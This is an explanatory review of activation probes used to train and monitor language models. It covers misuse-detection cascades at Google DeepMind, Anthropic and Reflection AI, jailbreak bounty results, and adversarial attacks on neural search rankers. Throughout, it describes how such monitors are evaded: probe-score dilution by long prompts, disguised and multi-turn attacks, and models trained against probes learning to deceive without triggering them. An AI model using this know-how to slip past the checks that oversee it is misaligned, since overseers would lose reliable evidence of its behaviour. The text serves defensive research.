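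Some AI safety researchers think developers should never train on signals from inside a model. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two influential statements of this view. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique".

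They argue for keeping the probe as an independent test. If a probe for deception plays no part in training, a low score is evidence that the model isn't deceptive. Once training has rewarded low scores, a low score could also mean that the model has become deceptive in a way the probe misses. Developers would lose this evidence when they most need it, because a capable model may be able to make its answers look good whatever is going on inside it. The blog post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) raises this objection to the plans of Goodfire, the company behind Prasad and colleagues' experiment, but leaves open whether Goodfire's newer methods avoid the problem.

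Goodfire argues that developers understand too little of what training produces, and compares training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket. Signals from inside the model could let developers guide the process. Prasad and colleagues describe the principle behind their hallucination work as "not fighting gradient descent", meaning that behaving well should be an easier way to earn the reward than fooling the probe. Supporters of this research also point out that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that no one has shown that hidden states are always a worse choice than text. Some properties, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason, may not be visible in the text.

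Byrnes takes a position between the two. He accepts the critics' argument about ordinary language models and thinks the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea. But he argues that human compassion works in a somewhat similar way, because a person's reward system responds to what they believe about a friend's suffering. In his account, the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward doesn't directly reshape the beliefs it depends on. An AI system with the same separation might avoid the most obvious failure. In a later note, he concedes that if such a system happened to deceive without triggering the probe, the reward would still reinforce the deception. Freezing the scoring model doesn't prevent this kind of failure, called semantic evasion, either.

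The two sides also disagree about refitting probes during training. Critics argue that constant refitting pushes the model toward hidden states that no probe can read, whereas a new probe might still work after training against a fixed one. The harmfulness experiment gives some evidence against this. New linear probes fitted after training reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. But the models were fairly small and the training was limited, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimization would do.

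A possible compromise is to train against some monitors and keep others for testing. This works only if fooling one monitor doesn't also fool the rest. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes stayed fairly accurate, but an experiment by Wong and colleagues with text-based judges is less encouraging. Training against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by between 30% and 34%.

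## How activation probes perform in deployed AI systems

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, whereas in the training experiments the model changed while a probe was scoring it. The difficulty in deployment comes from users, who send text unlike the examples the probe learned from. Google DeepMind has put probes into live versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has run one on a month of Claude traffic to detect help with weapons of mass destruction, and Reflection AI has built one for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. These probes filter text rather than rank it, but they show how well hidden-state scores work on varied traffic.

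### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, which combined a request with entire codebases. The long prompts with harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes the score of a harmful passage. Suppose each token in a 200-token harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0. The probe flags the request in a 1,000-token prompt, where the average is 0.2, but misses it in a 900,000-token prompt, where the average is almost exactly −1. In the real tests, the averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

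An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, with learned weights, much as the hidden-state reward of Guo and colleagues does:

score = Σ exp(**q**·**y**ⱼ)(**v**·**y**ⱼ) / Σ exp(**q**·**y**ⱼ)

Here **y**ⱼ is a processed version of token *j*'s hidden state, **v** gives the token's score and **q** gives its weight. The full version adds up several such scores. Hundreds of thousands of small weights can together outweigh a few large ones, which probably explains why this probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

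Taking the highest token score instead of an average removes the dilution. MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, scores every token in several ways, takes the highest value of each score in the prompt, and adds these values up. It missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with more scores per token flagged 82% of them. These false alarms are an example of the winner's curse, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a falsely high score. If every token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a falsely high score, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance.

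As a compromise, the researchers chose a design that computes the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. This reduces the effect of a stray token without averaging away a harmful passage.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
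| Highest tokens (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the design, but training then required 22 times as many resources. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced designs similar to MultiMax without being given the idea.

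### Other changes in the data

Length was the easier problem to solve. The selected probe did much worse on attacks spread over several turns of conversation and on attacks that another language model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt's text and judged whether it was harmful.

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
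| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Other harmless short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The probe had a combined error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The combined error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a product in which attacks are rare, but it means the combined error can be low despite a 42% miss rate on disguised attacks.

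No probe design did best everywhere. One missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. This trade-off is unusually hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

In the disguised attacks, the attacking model made only one attempt per request, and a separate check confirmed that the resulting answer was harmful. An attacker who could keep trying would presumably do better. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defense. When they used AlphaEvolve to strengthen the test attacks, it sometimes found prompts that crashed the server, because their proxy measure counted a missing response as a success.

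### Monitoring an agent while it works

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token of a session, including the user's requests and the model's reasoning, answers and tool use. A probe that reads only prompts can't detect whether the model went on to help. This probe runs on Reflection AI's model Beam and has about 350,000 trainable parameters. After each token, it updates a summary of 128 numbers, so each score can reflect what came earlier.

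The training data consisted of 52,387 conversations. About half came from real deployments, a third came from an automated system that tried to get models to misbehave, and two outside vendors supplied the rest. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and worked through a fixed set of policy questions about every chunk. When an answer was uncertain, the model followed both possibilities and labeled the chunk only if they led to the same verdict. This produced about a million labeled chunks.

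A probe trained with one label per conversation was slightly better at recognizing harmful conversations than the same kind of probe trained on labeled chunks, but much worse at finding the harmful part. It scored 0.641 at locating harmful requests, compared with 0.900 for the probe trained on chunks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Alfano and colleagues set thresholds for the probe and for three language models that judged the text, so that each would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, the best of the three at finding harmful chunks.

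| Test result | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe was mostly better at locating harm within a conversation, since the two monitors were nearly equal at identifying which conversations contained any. Few services could tolerate interrupting 5% of harmless sessions. With the false-positive limit lowered from 5% to 1%, the probe detected 65% of harmful chunks and 80% of harmful conversations.

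The same judge labeled the training and test data, which favors the probe. The probe had learned from a million examples how the judge applied the policy, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers reviewed chunks that the judge had labeled harmless but the probe had flagged in harmful conversations, many appeared to be harmful, so the true false-alarm rate for chunks is probably lower than 10.8%.

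Training the probe on simulated software tools and testing it on real ones lowered its score by only about 0.01. But a probe trained only on conversations from the automated red-teaming system scored 0.937 on new conversations from that system and 0.698 on conversations from deployments and vendors. A mixed training set of about the same size raised the score on deployment and vendor conversations to 0.836 and barely changed the score on red-teaming ones. More red-teaming conversations would probably not have closed the gap.

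The text-based judges outperformed the probe on two outside datasets when false alarms had to be rare. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, but Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. On single questions about cyberattacks, all three language models detected more than the probe did at low false-alarm rates.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Because probes cost little to run and larger models are often more accurate, developers combine them in a *cascade*. The probe scores every prompt, and only the uncertain cases go to the larger model. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost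 of sending Flash every prompt. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic's cascade uses a single threshold to decide which conversations the probe passes to a larger model. Suppose a service with such a cascade handles ten million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The probe flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the conversations it receives, the larger model flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

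| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Passed on by the probe | 950 | 499,950 |
| Flagged by the larger model | 855 | about 5,000 |

The larger model reads only 5% of the traffic. The cascade detects 85.5% of harmful conversations (0.95 × 0.90) and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones (0.05 × 0.01). Blocking on the probe's score alone would have interrupted half a million harmless conversations. Only about one in seven conversations the cascade flags is harmful, because harmless conversations are so much more common. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, that share would be about 63%.

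Of the 145 harmful conversations that go undetected, 50 never reach the larger model, so even a perfect second stage could not raise detection above 95%. The larger model's error rates in this example apply only to the conversations that the probe sends to it. These are harder than average to classify, so a developer who measured the larger model on ordinary traffic would probably overestimate its accuracy on them.

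In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the probe's score rises above a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both sides of the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the probe still affects the result after the classifier is called. Combining the scores helps if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, and they did to some extent. Their scores on a collection of jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more of these attempts than combining the two text classifiers.

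The probe has to classify an exchange before the answer is complete, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Ordinary training would therefore push it to score the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's harm scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position's error by a softmax of these averages, so the positions with the highest averages count most. Training then penalizes the probe only slightly for giving the innocent opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Alfano and colleagues adopted a variant of this method.

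Before Anthropic finished its system, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. In the finished system, the probe passed on about 5.5% of a month's traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. It adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

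Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system flagged, some of which may have been harmful. Anthropic is generous in also describing it as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the earlier design on live traffic, it flagged 0.073% of queries, so the drop from that was a little under a third.

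Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one for the company's internal traffic that begins with activation probes, then uses a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

### What attackers achieved

Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack several versions of their system. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

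| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. The one serious attack took 30 hours to find, and no attack obtained detailed answers to all eight questions.

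This is a strong result for the whole system, but it doesn't show that adding the probe made the system safer. The security gain is much less clear than the cost saving. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance of one or none would have been about 12%. These figures treat attempts as independent, which is only roughly true because people build on their earlier attempts.

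The absence of a universal attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. Participants in the bounty program didn't find one against the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other safeguards because an attacker can craft inputs that manipulate a model's final output, but manipulating its internal representations is much harder. The Gemini results only partly support this. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than the text-based judge, but it missed about twice as many disguised attacks. Attackers also don't need precise control of the hidden states, because they only need text that the probe misclassifies.

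Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 kinds of forbidden behavior, and 1,282 had succeeded. The probe flagged all but 87 of the successful attacks, most of them before the answer began. Blocking those attacks would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The 87 it missed covered 16 of the 88 behaviors, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can make many attempts and needs only one success.

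Shade received no feedback from the probe, so the test measured how many existing attacks the probe would catch, not how an attacker would respond to it. Alfano and colleagues say it is an open question whether probes are robust to models that deliberately evade monitoring, particularly when developers use probe scores for optimization. They are interested in doing this themselves by using the scores as a training signal.

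### From flagging conversations to ranking answers

The Gemini probe reads only the prompt, so it would give ten answers to the same prompt the same score and could not be used to choose among them. Kramár and colleagues list probes for model outputs as future work.

The other two probes do read answers, but their developers measured how well the scores separate harmful from harmless text across many conversations. A ranker depends instead on the order of the scores within one batch. A probe might detect dangerous subjects reliably enough to flag nearly every harmful conversation, yet give almost the same score to a refusal and a set of instructions on the same subject. The chunk labels of Alfano and colleagues should help, because they train the probe to score a refusal as harmless even after a harmful request.

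Answer length could also distort a ranking. These monitors raise an alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any point, so a long answer has more chances to trigger one. A ranker that used each answer's highest harm score would tend to favor short answers, whether or not they were safer.

A filter's error rates on general traffic are also a poor guide to the share of harmful answers it passes to a ranker during an attack. In the worked example, 145 harmful conversations got through among nearly ten million, a contamination of about one in 69,000. Suppose the same cascade filters ten answers to a single prompt, and a jailbreak has made eight of them harmful. If its error rates stay the same, it will accept 1.16 harmful answers and 2 safe ones on average, and contamination rises to about 37%. It could be higher, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and a probe that misses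 one harmful answer may miss the rest for the same reason.

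## Attacks on neural search rankers in the laboratory

Shade, the automated attacker in Reflection AI's tests, received no feedback from the probe that later scored its attempts. Search researchers have often run the harder kind of test, in which someone writes text to raise a neural network's ranking score. Their rankers measure relevance, not safety, but some score text in nearly the same way as a hidden-state ranker.

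### Two kinds of search model

A modern search system usually works in two stages, according to *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). First, a *dense retriever* picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents. It turns the query and each document into vectors separately, so the system can compute the document vectors in advance. A *neural ranking model* then orders the candidates. It reads the query and a document together and can compare them word by word, but it has to run again for every candidate.

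One formula covers both kinds of model:

f(*q*, *d*) = g(ψ(*q*), φ(*d*), η(*q*, *d*))

Here ψ extracts features from the query, φ from the document, and η from the query-document pair, and g combines these features into a score. According to *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a dense retriever usually has no η, and its g is typically a dot product or cosine similarity.

Du and colleagues' safety ranker also scores by cosine similarity, but it isn't a pure dense retriever, because its vector for each answer already contains information about the request. Evidence about both kinds of search model is therefore relevant.

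In an early study, *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared neural rankers with older methods on five tests of robustness, including altered queries and manipulated documents. The neural models were less robust in most cases, although some were more robust than the older methods on two of the five tests.

### How studies define an attack

An *adversarial document* is a document altered to get a rank it doesn't merit. In most studies, the attacker wants to move one chosen document into the top 10 or top 100 results for one query. In *corpus poisoning*, the attacker adds documents to the collection, often to spoil the results of many queries at once.

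Most studies assume a black-box attacker who sees the ranked results but not the scores. The attacker can train a substitute model on those results and use it to plan the attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with an attack on the real model. The method moved 69.9% of a mixed set of documents into the top 100 using a substitute, and 71.1% with full access to the retriever. In a similar comparison by Wei and colleagues, the figures were 74.3% and 77.1%. Keeping the weights secret gave little protection because attackers could learn almost as much from the ranked lists.

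Studies also limit how the document may change. Liu and colleagues (2023) allowed 50 words in a full document and 20 in a short passage to be replaced with words of similar meaning. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) left the original text alone and added a sentence that had to be fluent and could not answer the query directly. Wei and colleagues allowed noticeable changes, since an advertiser may only need the page to be retrieved.

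### Moving a document up the ranking

The broadest recent results come from a May 2026 study by Bigdeli and colleagues, who trained language models to write the added sentence, using a ranker's responses as feedback. They tested the sentences on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short web passages, with queries from the collection and from two years of the TREC search evaluations. For each query, a keyword search retrieved 1,000 candidate passages, and a small neural ranking model called MiniLM ordered them. The targets were five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and the five ranked last.

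The table shows the results for the stronger of the two trained language models.

| Queries | Starting rank | Reached top 10 | Reached top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 51–100 | 44.5% | 95.8% |
| MS MARCO | 996–1,000 | 22.2% | 70.5% |
| TREC 2019 | 51–100 | 79.5% | 98.4% |
| TREC 2019 | 996–1,000 | 56.9% | 84.1% |
| TREC 2020 | 51–100 | 79.7% | 98.0% |
| TREC 2020 | 996–1,000 | 53.8% | 81.4% |

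At least 99% of the passages in every group rose in rank. The added sentence averaged about 20 tokens, which is a lot for a short passage. For targets that started between ranks 51 and 100, the new method was barely better than the best earlier one, which moved 43.5% of the MS MARCO passages into the top 10. The improvement was mostly for targets that started at the bottom of the list, where the best earlier method moved 12.2% into the top 10.

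To produce each test passage, Bigdeli and colleagues score several versions with the ranker and keep the one that ranks highest, which is best-of-N sampling by the attacker. The figures above depend on that feedback, although the trained model is described as needing no further access to the ranker.

In the same experiment, training the text generator on a ranker's preferences made the attack succeed more often. When trained only to imitate successful examples, the model moved 25.6% of the MS MARCO passages that started higher in the ranking into the top 10. Adding direct preference optimization, the method Wehner and Fritz used to reduce toxicity, raised this to 44.5%. For the bottom passages, the share rose from 9.2% to 22.2%.

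### Whether the attack works on other rankers

Bigdeli and colleagues tested the altered MS MARCO passages on four more rankers, because a sentence that exploits a quirk of one model might fail on another.

| Ranker | How it works | Higher-starting passages in top 10 | Bottom passages in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (the original target) | Reads query and passage together | 44.5% | 22.2% |
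| DistilRoBERTa | Reads query and passage together | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| ELECTRA | Reads query and passage together | 43.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Compares vectors | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | Language model that orders a list | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The attack worked almost as well on models of the same kind as its target, but less well on the other two. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the starting ranks came from MiniLM and the other models ranked the original passages differently. Qwen3-Embedding's way of scoring text is the most similar to the safety ranker's, and the attack still moved more than a quarter of the higher-starting passages into that model's top 10. However, the model ranked only 1,000 candidates, while a retriever that searches the whole collection compares each passage with millions of others.

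### A crude attack that beat sophisticated ones

Before designing their own attack in 2023, Liu and colleagues tested a dense retriever against two existing attacks from work on neural ranking models. PRADA swaps words for near-synonyms, and PAT adds a short phrase. For comparison, they also tried term spamming, an old trick that fills part of a document with words from the query. The retriever searched 3.2 million web documents, and an attack succeeded if the altered document reached the top 100.

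| Method | Started at 101–200 | Started below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Term spamming | 88.1% | 35.8% |
| PRADA | 74.7% | 33.0% |
| PAT | 70.2% | 27.1% |
| New method for dense retrievers | 92.3% | 50.2% |

Term spamming beat both of the more sophisticated attacks, PRADA and PAT. It also beat them on shorter passages, except that PRADA did slightly better on those that started below rank 10,000. The researchers attribute this to PRADA and PAT exploiting detailed interactions between the words of the query and the document. Those interactions matter less in a dense retriever, which condenses each text into a vector before comparing them.

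If the researchers had tested only PRADA and PAT, the retriever would have looked more robust than it was. A safety ranker could also look more robust than it is if its developers tested it only with existing jailbreaks and not with harmful answers that contain refusal wording.

Term spamming is easy to notice, however. At its strictest setting, a spam filter flagged 90% of the documents filled with query words and 44% of those altered by the new method. Human annotators judged 82% of a small sample from the new method to be unaltered, compared with 85% for real documents and 6% for term spamming.

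### Getting past both stages

The retriever must select an altered document before the neural ranking model can promote it. When Liu and colleagues used PRADA against the ranking model alone, 96.7% of the documents rose in rank. But when they gave the same altered documents to the retriever, it ranked 55.7% of them lower than before and left 38.6% out of the candidate set.

Fooling the retriever didn't guarantee success in the second stage either. Of the mixed documents that the 2023 method pushed into the top 100, the neural ranking model placed only 2.1% in its top 10. Wei and colleagues raised this to 8.2% with a newer attack, published in July 2026, which can add whole stretches of text. It also moved 55.4% of documents ranked 101–200, and 34.9% of those ranked below 1,000, into the retriever's top 10. Most of their figures for older attacks match the 2023 paper's to the decimal, so those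 figures don't independently confirm the earlier results.

Two models in sequence can therefore protect a system better than one if they make different mistakes. The transfer results above suggest that a second model of the same design would add much less protection. This supports pairing a hidden-state ranker with a text-based filter, as the probe cascades do, rather than with a second ranker that reads the same hidden states.

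### Adding documents to a collection

An attacker who can add pages to a collection doesn't need to start from an existing document. Wei and colleagues give Wikipedia as one example, since anyone can edit it and many systems draw on it. If the attacker only wants to push useful results down, the added text may not even need to make sense.

Bigdeli and colleagues review several studies of corpus poisoning. Zhong and colleagues added a small number of passages and misled dense retrievers on many queries, including some on subjects outside the original data. Li and colleagues later found that such passages transferred poorly between retrievers but still had a strong effect when they made up a small fraction of the collection. Another attack required no knowledge of users' queries. Most of this work concerns dense retrievers, but *VerTox* (2026) extends corpus poisoning to neural ranking models.

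A chatbot user can't add answers to the selector's pool, so there is no direct equivalent for a safety ranker. A more relevant risk is that one kind of text might score well for many requests. A search ranker has some protection against this because a document has to match the subject of the query. The safety ranker of Du and colleagues learns to give safe answers high scores whatever the subject, so a style that it wrongly treats as safe could also work on many subjects, though no one has tested this.

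### Detecting altered documents

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, tested detectors on passages altered by PRADA, PAT and a third method, IDEM, which adds a linking sentence. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa distinguished altered passages from originals with 98% accuracy when it was trained on all three attacks. When it was trained only on PRADA, its accuracy was no better than guessing, at 50.1% on PAT and 49.9% on IDEM, because it classified nearly every passage as normal.

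General checks on text quality don't need examples of attacks, but they were less accurate. On the combined test set, accuracy was about 59% for a spam score, 61% for a measure of how predictable the wording was, and 73% for a check for grammatical acceptability.

The researchers then measured how each detector affected search results, using the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Each query scores 1 if the first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and 0 if none is in the top ten. The average over all queries was 0.392 before the attack and 0.360 after the researchers added up to three altered passages per query.

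| Detector | MRR after removing flagged passages |
|---|---|
| No detector | 0.360 |
| Spam score | 0.122 |
| Predictability of wording | 0.273 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa, reading the passage only | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa, reading the query and passage | 0.345 |

All three general checks did more damage than the attacks because they removed so many relevant passages. When their thresholds were raised enough to avoid this, they removed almost nothing.

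Reading the query as well as the passage raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 98% to 99.4%, but made the search results worse than they were with no detector. Chen and colleagues explain that altered passages look relevant to the query, so the classifier partly learned to flag relevance. It discarded a relevant passage for about 13 queries in 100, compared with 2 in 100 when it read only the passage. A detector for harmful answers that imitate refusals could make a similar mistake and discard real refusals.

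These detectors were tested only on existing attacks, not against an attacker who knew about the detectors. The sentences that Bigdeli and colleagues generated give some idea of what a more careful attacker could do. They scored as well as the original text on grammatical acceptability, and a spam filter flagged the altered passages about as often as the originals. Neither check had been trained on examples of the new attack, though, and a classifier that had been might catch many of the altered passages.

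### Training on attacks and hiding words

Developers can also make the ranker itself harder to fool. In *adversarial training*, the model learns from examples altered to mislead it. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of adversarial training with its own defense, which scores 50 to 200 copies of each document, each with a random share of the words hidden, and averages the results. A few altered words therefore affect only some of the copies.

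The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against a ranker built on the language model BERT. The paper labels these figures "defense success" in its captions but discusses them as attack success in its text. The last column gives the MRR without an attack.

| Ranker | Term spamming | PAT | PRADA | Ordinary MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.9% | 29.3% | 78.6% | 0.871 |
| Trained with small changes to its word vectors | 73.8% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 0.826 |
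| Trained on texts altered by PAT | 57.1% | 26.8% | 31.0% | Not reported |
| 60% of words hidden | 33.3% | 14.6% | 33.3% | 0.836 |

Adversarial training helped against term spamming and PRADA but not much against PAT, even when the training texts came from PAT. The version of adversarial training that changes word vectors also made the ranker more vulnerable to a fourth attack, whose success rate rose from 51.2% to 75.6%. The percentages are consistent with only 41 or 42 attempts per attack, so small differences mean little. For example, training on PAT's texts appears to have stopped one more PAT attack out of 41.

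Hiding 60% of the words reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The masked ranker started from a slightly different version of BERT with an MRR of 0.857 and lost 0.021. On the much larger MS MARCO query set, it lost only 0.002. Adversarial training on word vectors lowered MRR by 0.045. Hiding 90% of the words stopped more attacks, but the main accuracy comparison doesn't include that setting. The bigger drawback may be computation, since the ranker has to score so many copies.

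None of the attackers in this test had adapted to the defenses. An attacker who knew about the masking could spread the misleading wording through the document, so that some of it would remain in nearly every copy.

### Certified robustness

Masking can also support a mathematical guarantee. A ranker has *certified robustness* for a given query if no change within a stated limit can move a lower-ranked document into the top results. If correct, this guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the defense.

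Suppose a document has *T* words, an attacker replaces *R* of them, and each masked copy shows *k* words chosen at random. The chance that a copy shows none of the replaced words is

C(*T* − *R*, *k*) / C(*T*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Those copies are the same as before the attack, so their scores can't change. If scores range from 0 to 1, each of the other copies can gain at most 1, and the average score can rise by at most

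Δ = 1 − C(*T* − *R*, *k*) / C(*T*, *k*)

MS MARCO passages average 58 words. If an attacker replaces three of them and the system hides 60%, each copy shows 23 words and Δ is 0.79. If the system hides 90%, each copy shows six words and Δ falls to 0.28. The attack then can't lift a passage into the top ten if the passage's average score is more than 0.28 below the tenth result's. Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the ranker less text to score.

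An earlier method, CertDR, covered only swaps between known synonyms. It lowered MRR on MS MARCO from 0.343 to 0.319 and certified the top ten results for 9.5% of queries. *RobustMask* reports 58%, and also certifies more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text.

But the newer figures are doubtful because the paper's proof uses a smaller limit than Δ. It multiplies Δ by 1/C(*T*, *k*), which counts the probability of each mask twice. For example, suppose a document has two words, the attacker replaces one, and the system shows one at random. If the score is 1 when the new word is visible and 0 otherwise, the average score rises from 0 to 0.5, but the published formula allows a rise of at most 0.25. The method also uses the unaltered document to estimate how high the altered copies will score, and text written to fool the ranker may score much higher. The experiments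 may have used a sounder calculation, but the guarantee doesn't follow from the proof as published. The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on this proof.

### Limits of the comparison with search

A web page's author controls the whole text, but a chatbot user controls only the prompt. That prompt must get the model to comply and lead it to write an answer that the ranker overrates.

A chatbot user also gets less feedback, because they see only the winning answer. A page's author can watch its rank over time, and the laboratory attackers could see long ranked lists or try several versions of a document. The finding that attackers do nearly as well without the model's weights depended on ranked lists, so it may not hold when attackers see only the selector's choice.

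A harmful answer must remain useful to the person who asked for it. Search attacks have a similar constraint when the promoted page must keep its message, and Bigdeli and colleagues met it by leaving the original text in place. The closest equivalent would be a harmful answer surrounded by reassuring text. Corpus poisoning with meaningless passages has no equivalent here, because a meaningless answer would not help the user.

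The limits on editing used in search studies don't transfer well to harmful answers. These studies start with a known document and measure how much a few changes can raise its score. A harmful answer is usually new text with no original to compare it with, so a guarantee about replacing three words is of little use. Checks for clumsy wording are also unlikely to help, since language models write fluently whether or not the content is harmful.

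The two kinds of attack also have different standards of success. A search attack can succeed by getting one page into the top ten, but a safety ranker returns only one answer, so a harmful answer has to outscore every safe one in the batch. The top-ten rates in the search studies are therefore a poor estimate of how often a safety ranker would fail. But the safety ranker's batch is also much smaller. A page has to outrank at least 990 of 1,000 candidates to reach the top ten, while an answer has to outrank only nine others to win a batch of ten. A jailbreak can also reduce the number of safe answers in the batch, while the search attackers in these studies couldn't remove competing pages.

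Another difference is that search studies usually count a rise in rank as a success without checking whether the altered document has become more relevant. Adding a sentence about the query's subject may make a passage slightly more useful, so part of the rise may be deserved. A safety test would need a separate judge to decide whether the answer was still harmful.

Attacks on search rankers are a closer comparison when a developer trains a language model on the safety ranker's scores. The model writes the whole answer, as a page's author writes the whole page, and gets feedback on a large number of attempts. Bigdeli and colleagues trained a passage-writing model on the same kind of feedback, and its attacks also worked on rankers not used in its training.

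## Search engines and web spammers since the 1990s

Search companies change their scoring when people exploit it, unlike the rankers in those laboratory tests, which stayed fixed. The people exploiting it then look for another weakness. *Web spam* is web content or links made to get a page a search rank it doesn't merit. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* traces the concept to 1996.

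Most spammers work for money. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) cites estimates of what a typical spammer expected to earn in 2005: a few dollars for each sale through Amazon or eBay, about $6 for each Viagra sale, and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site. Because the commissions were small and few visitors bought anything, a spammer needed millions of page views to stay profitable.

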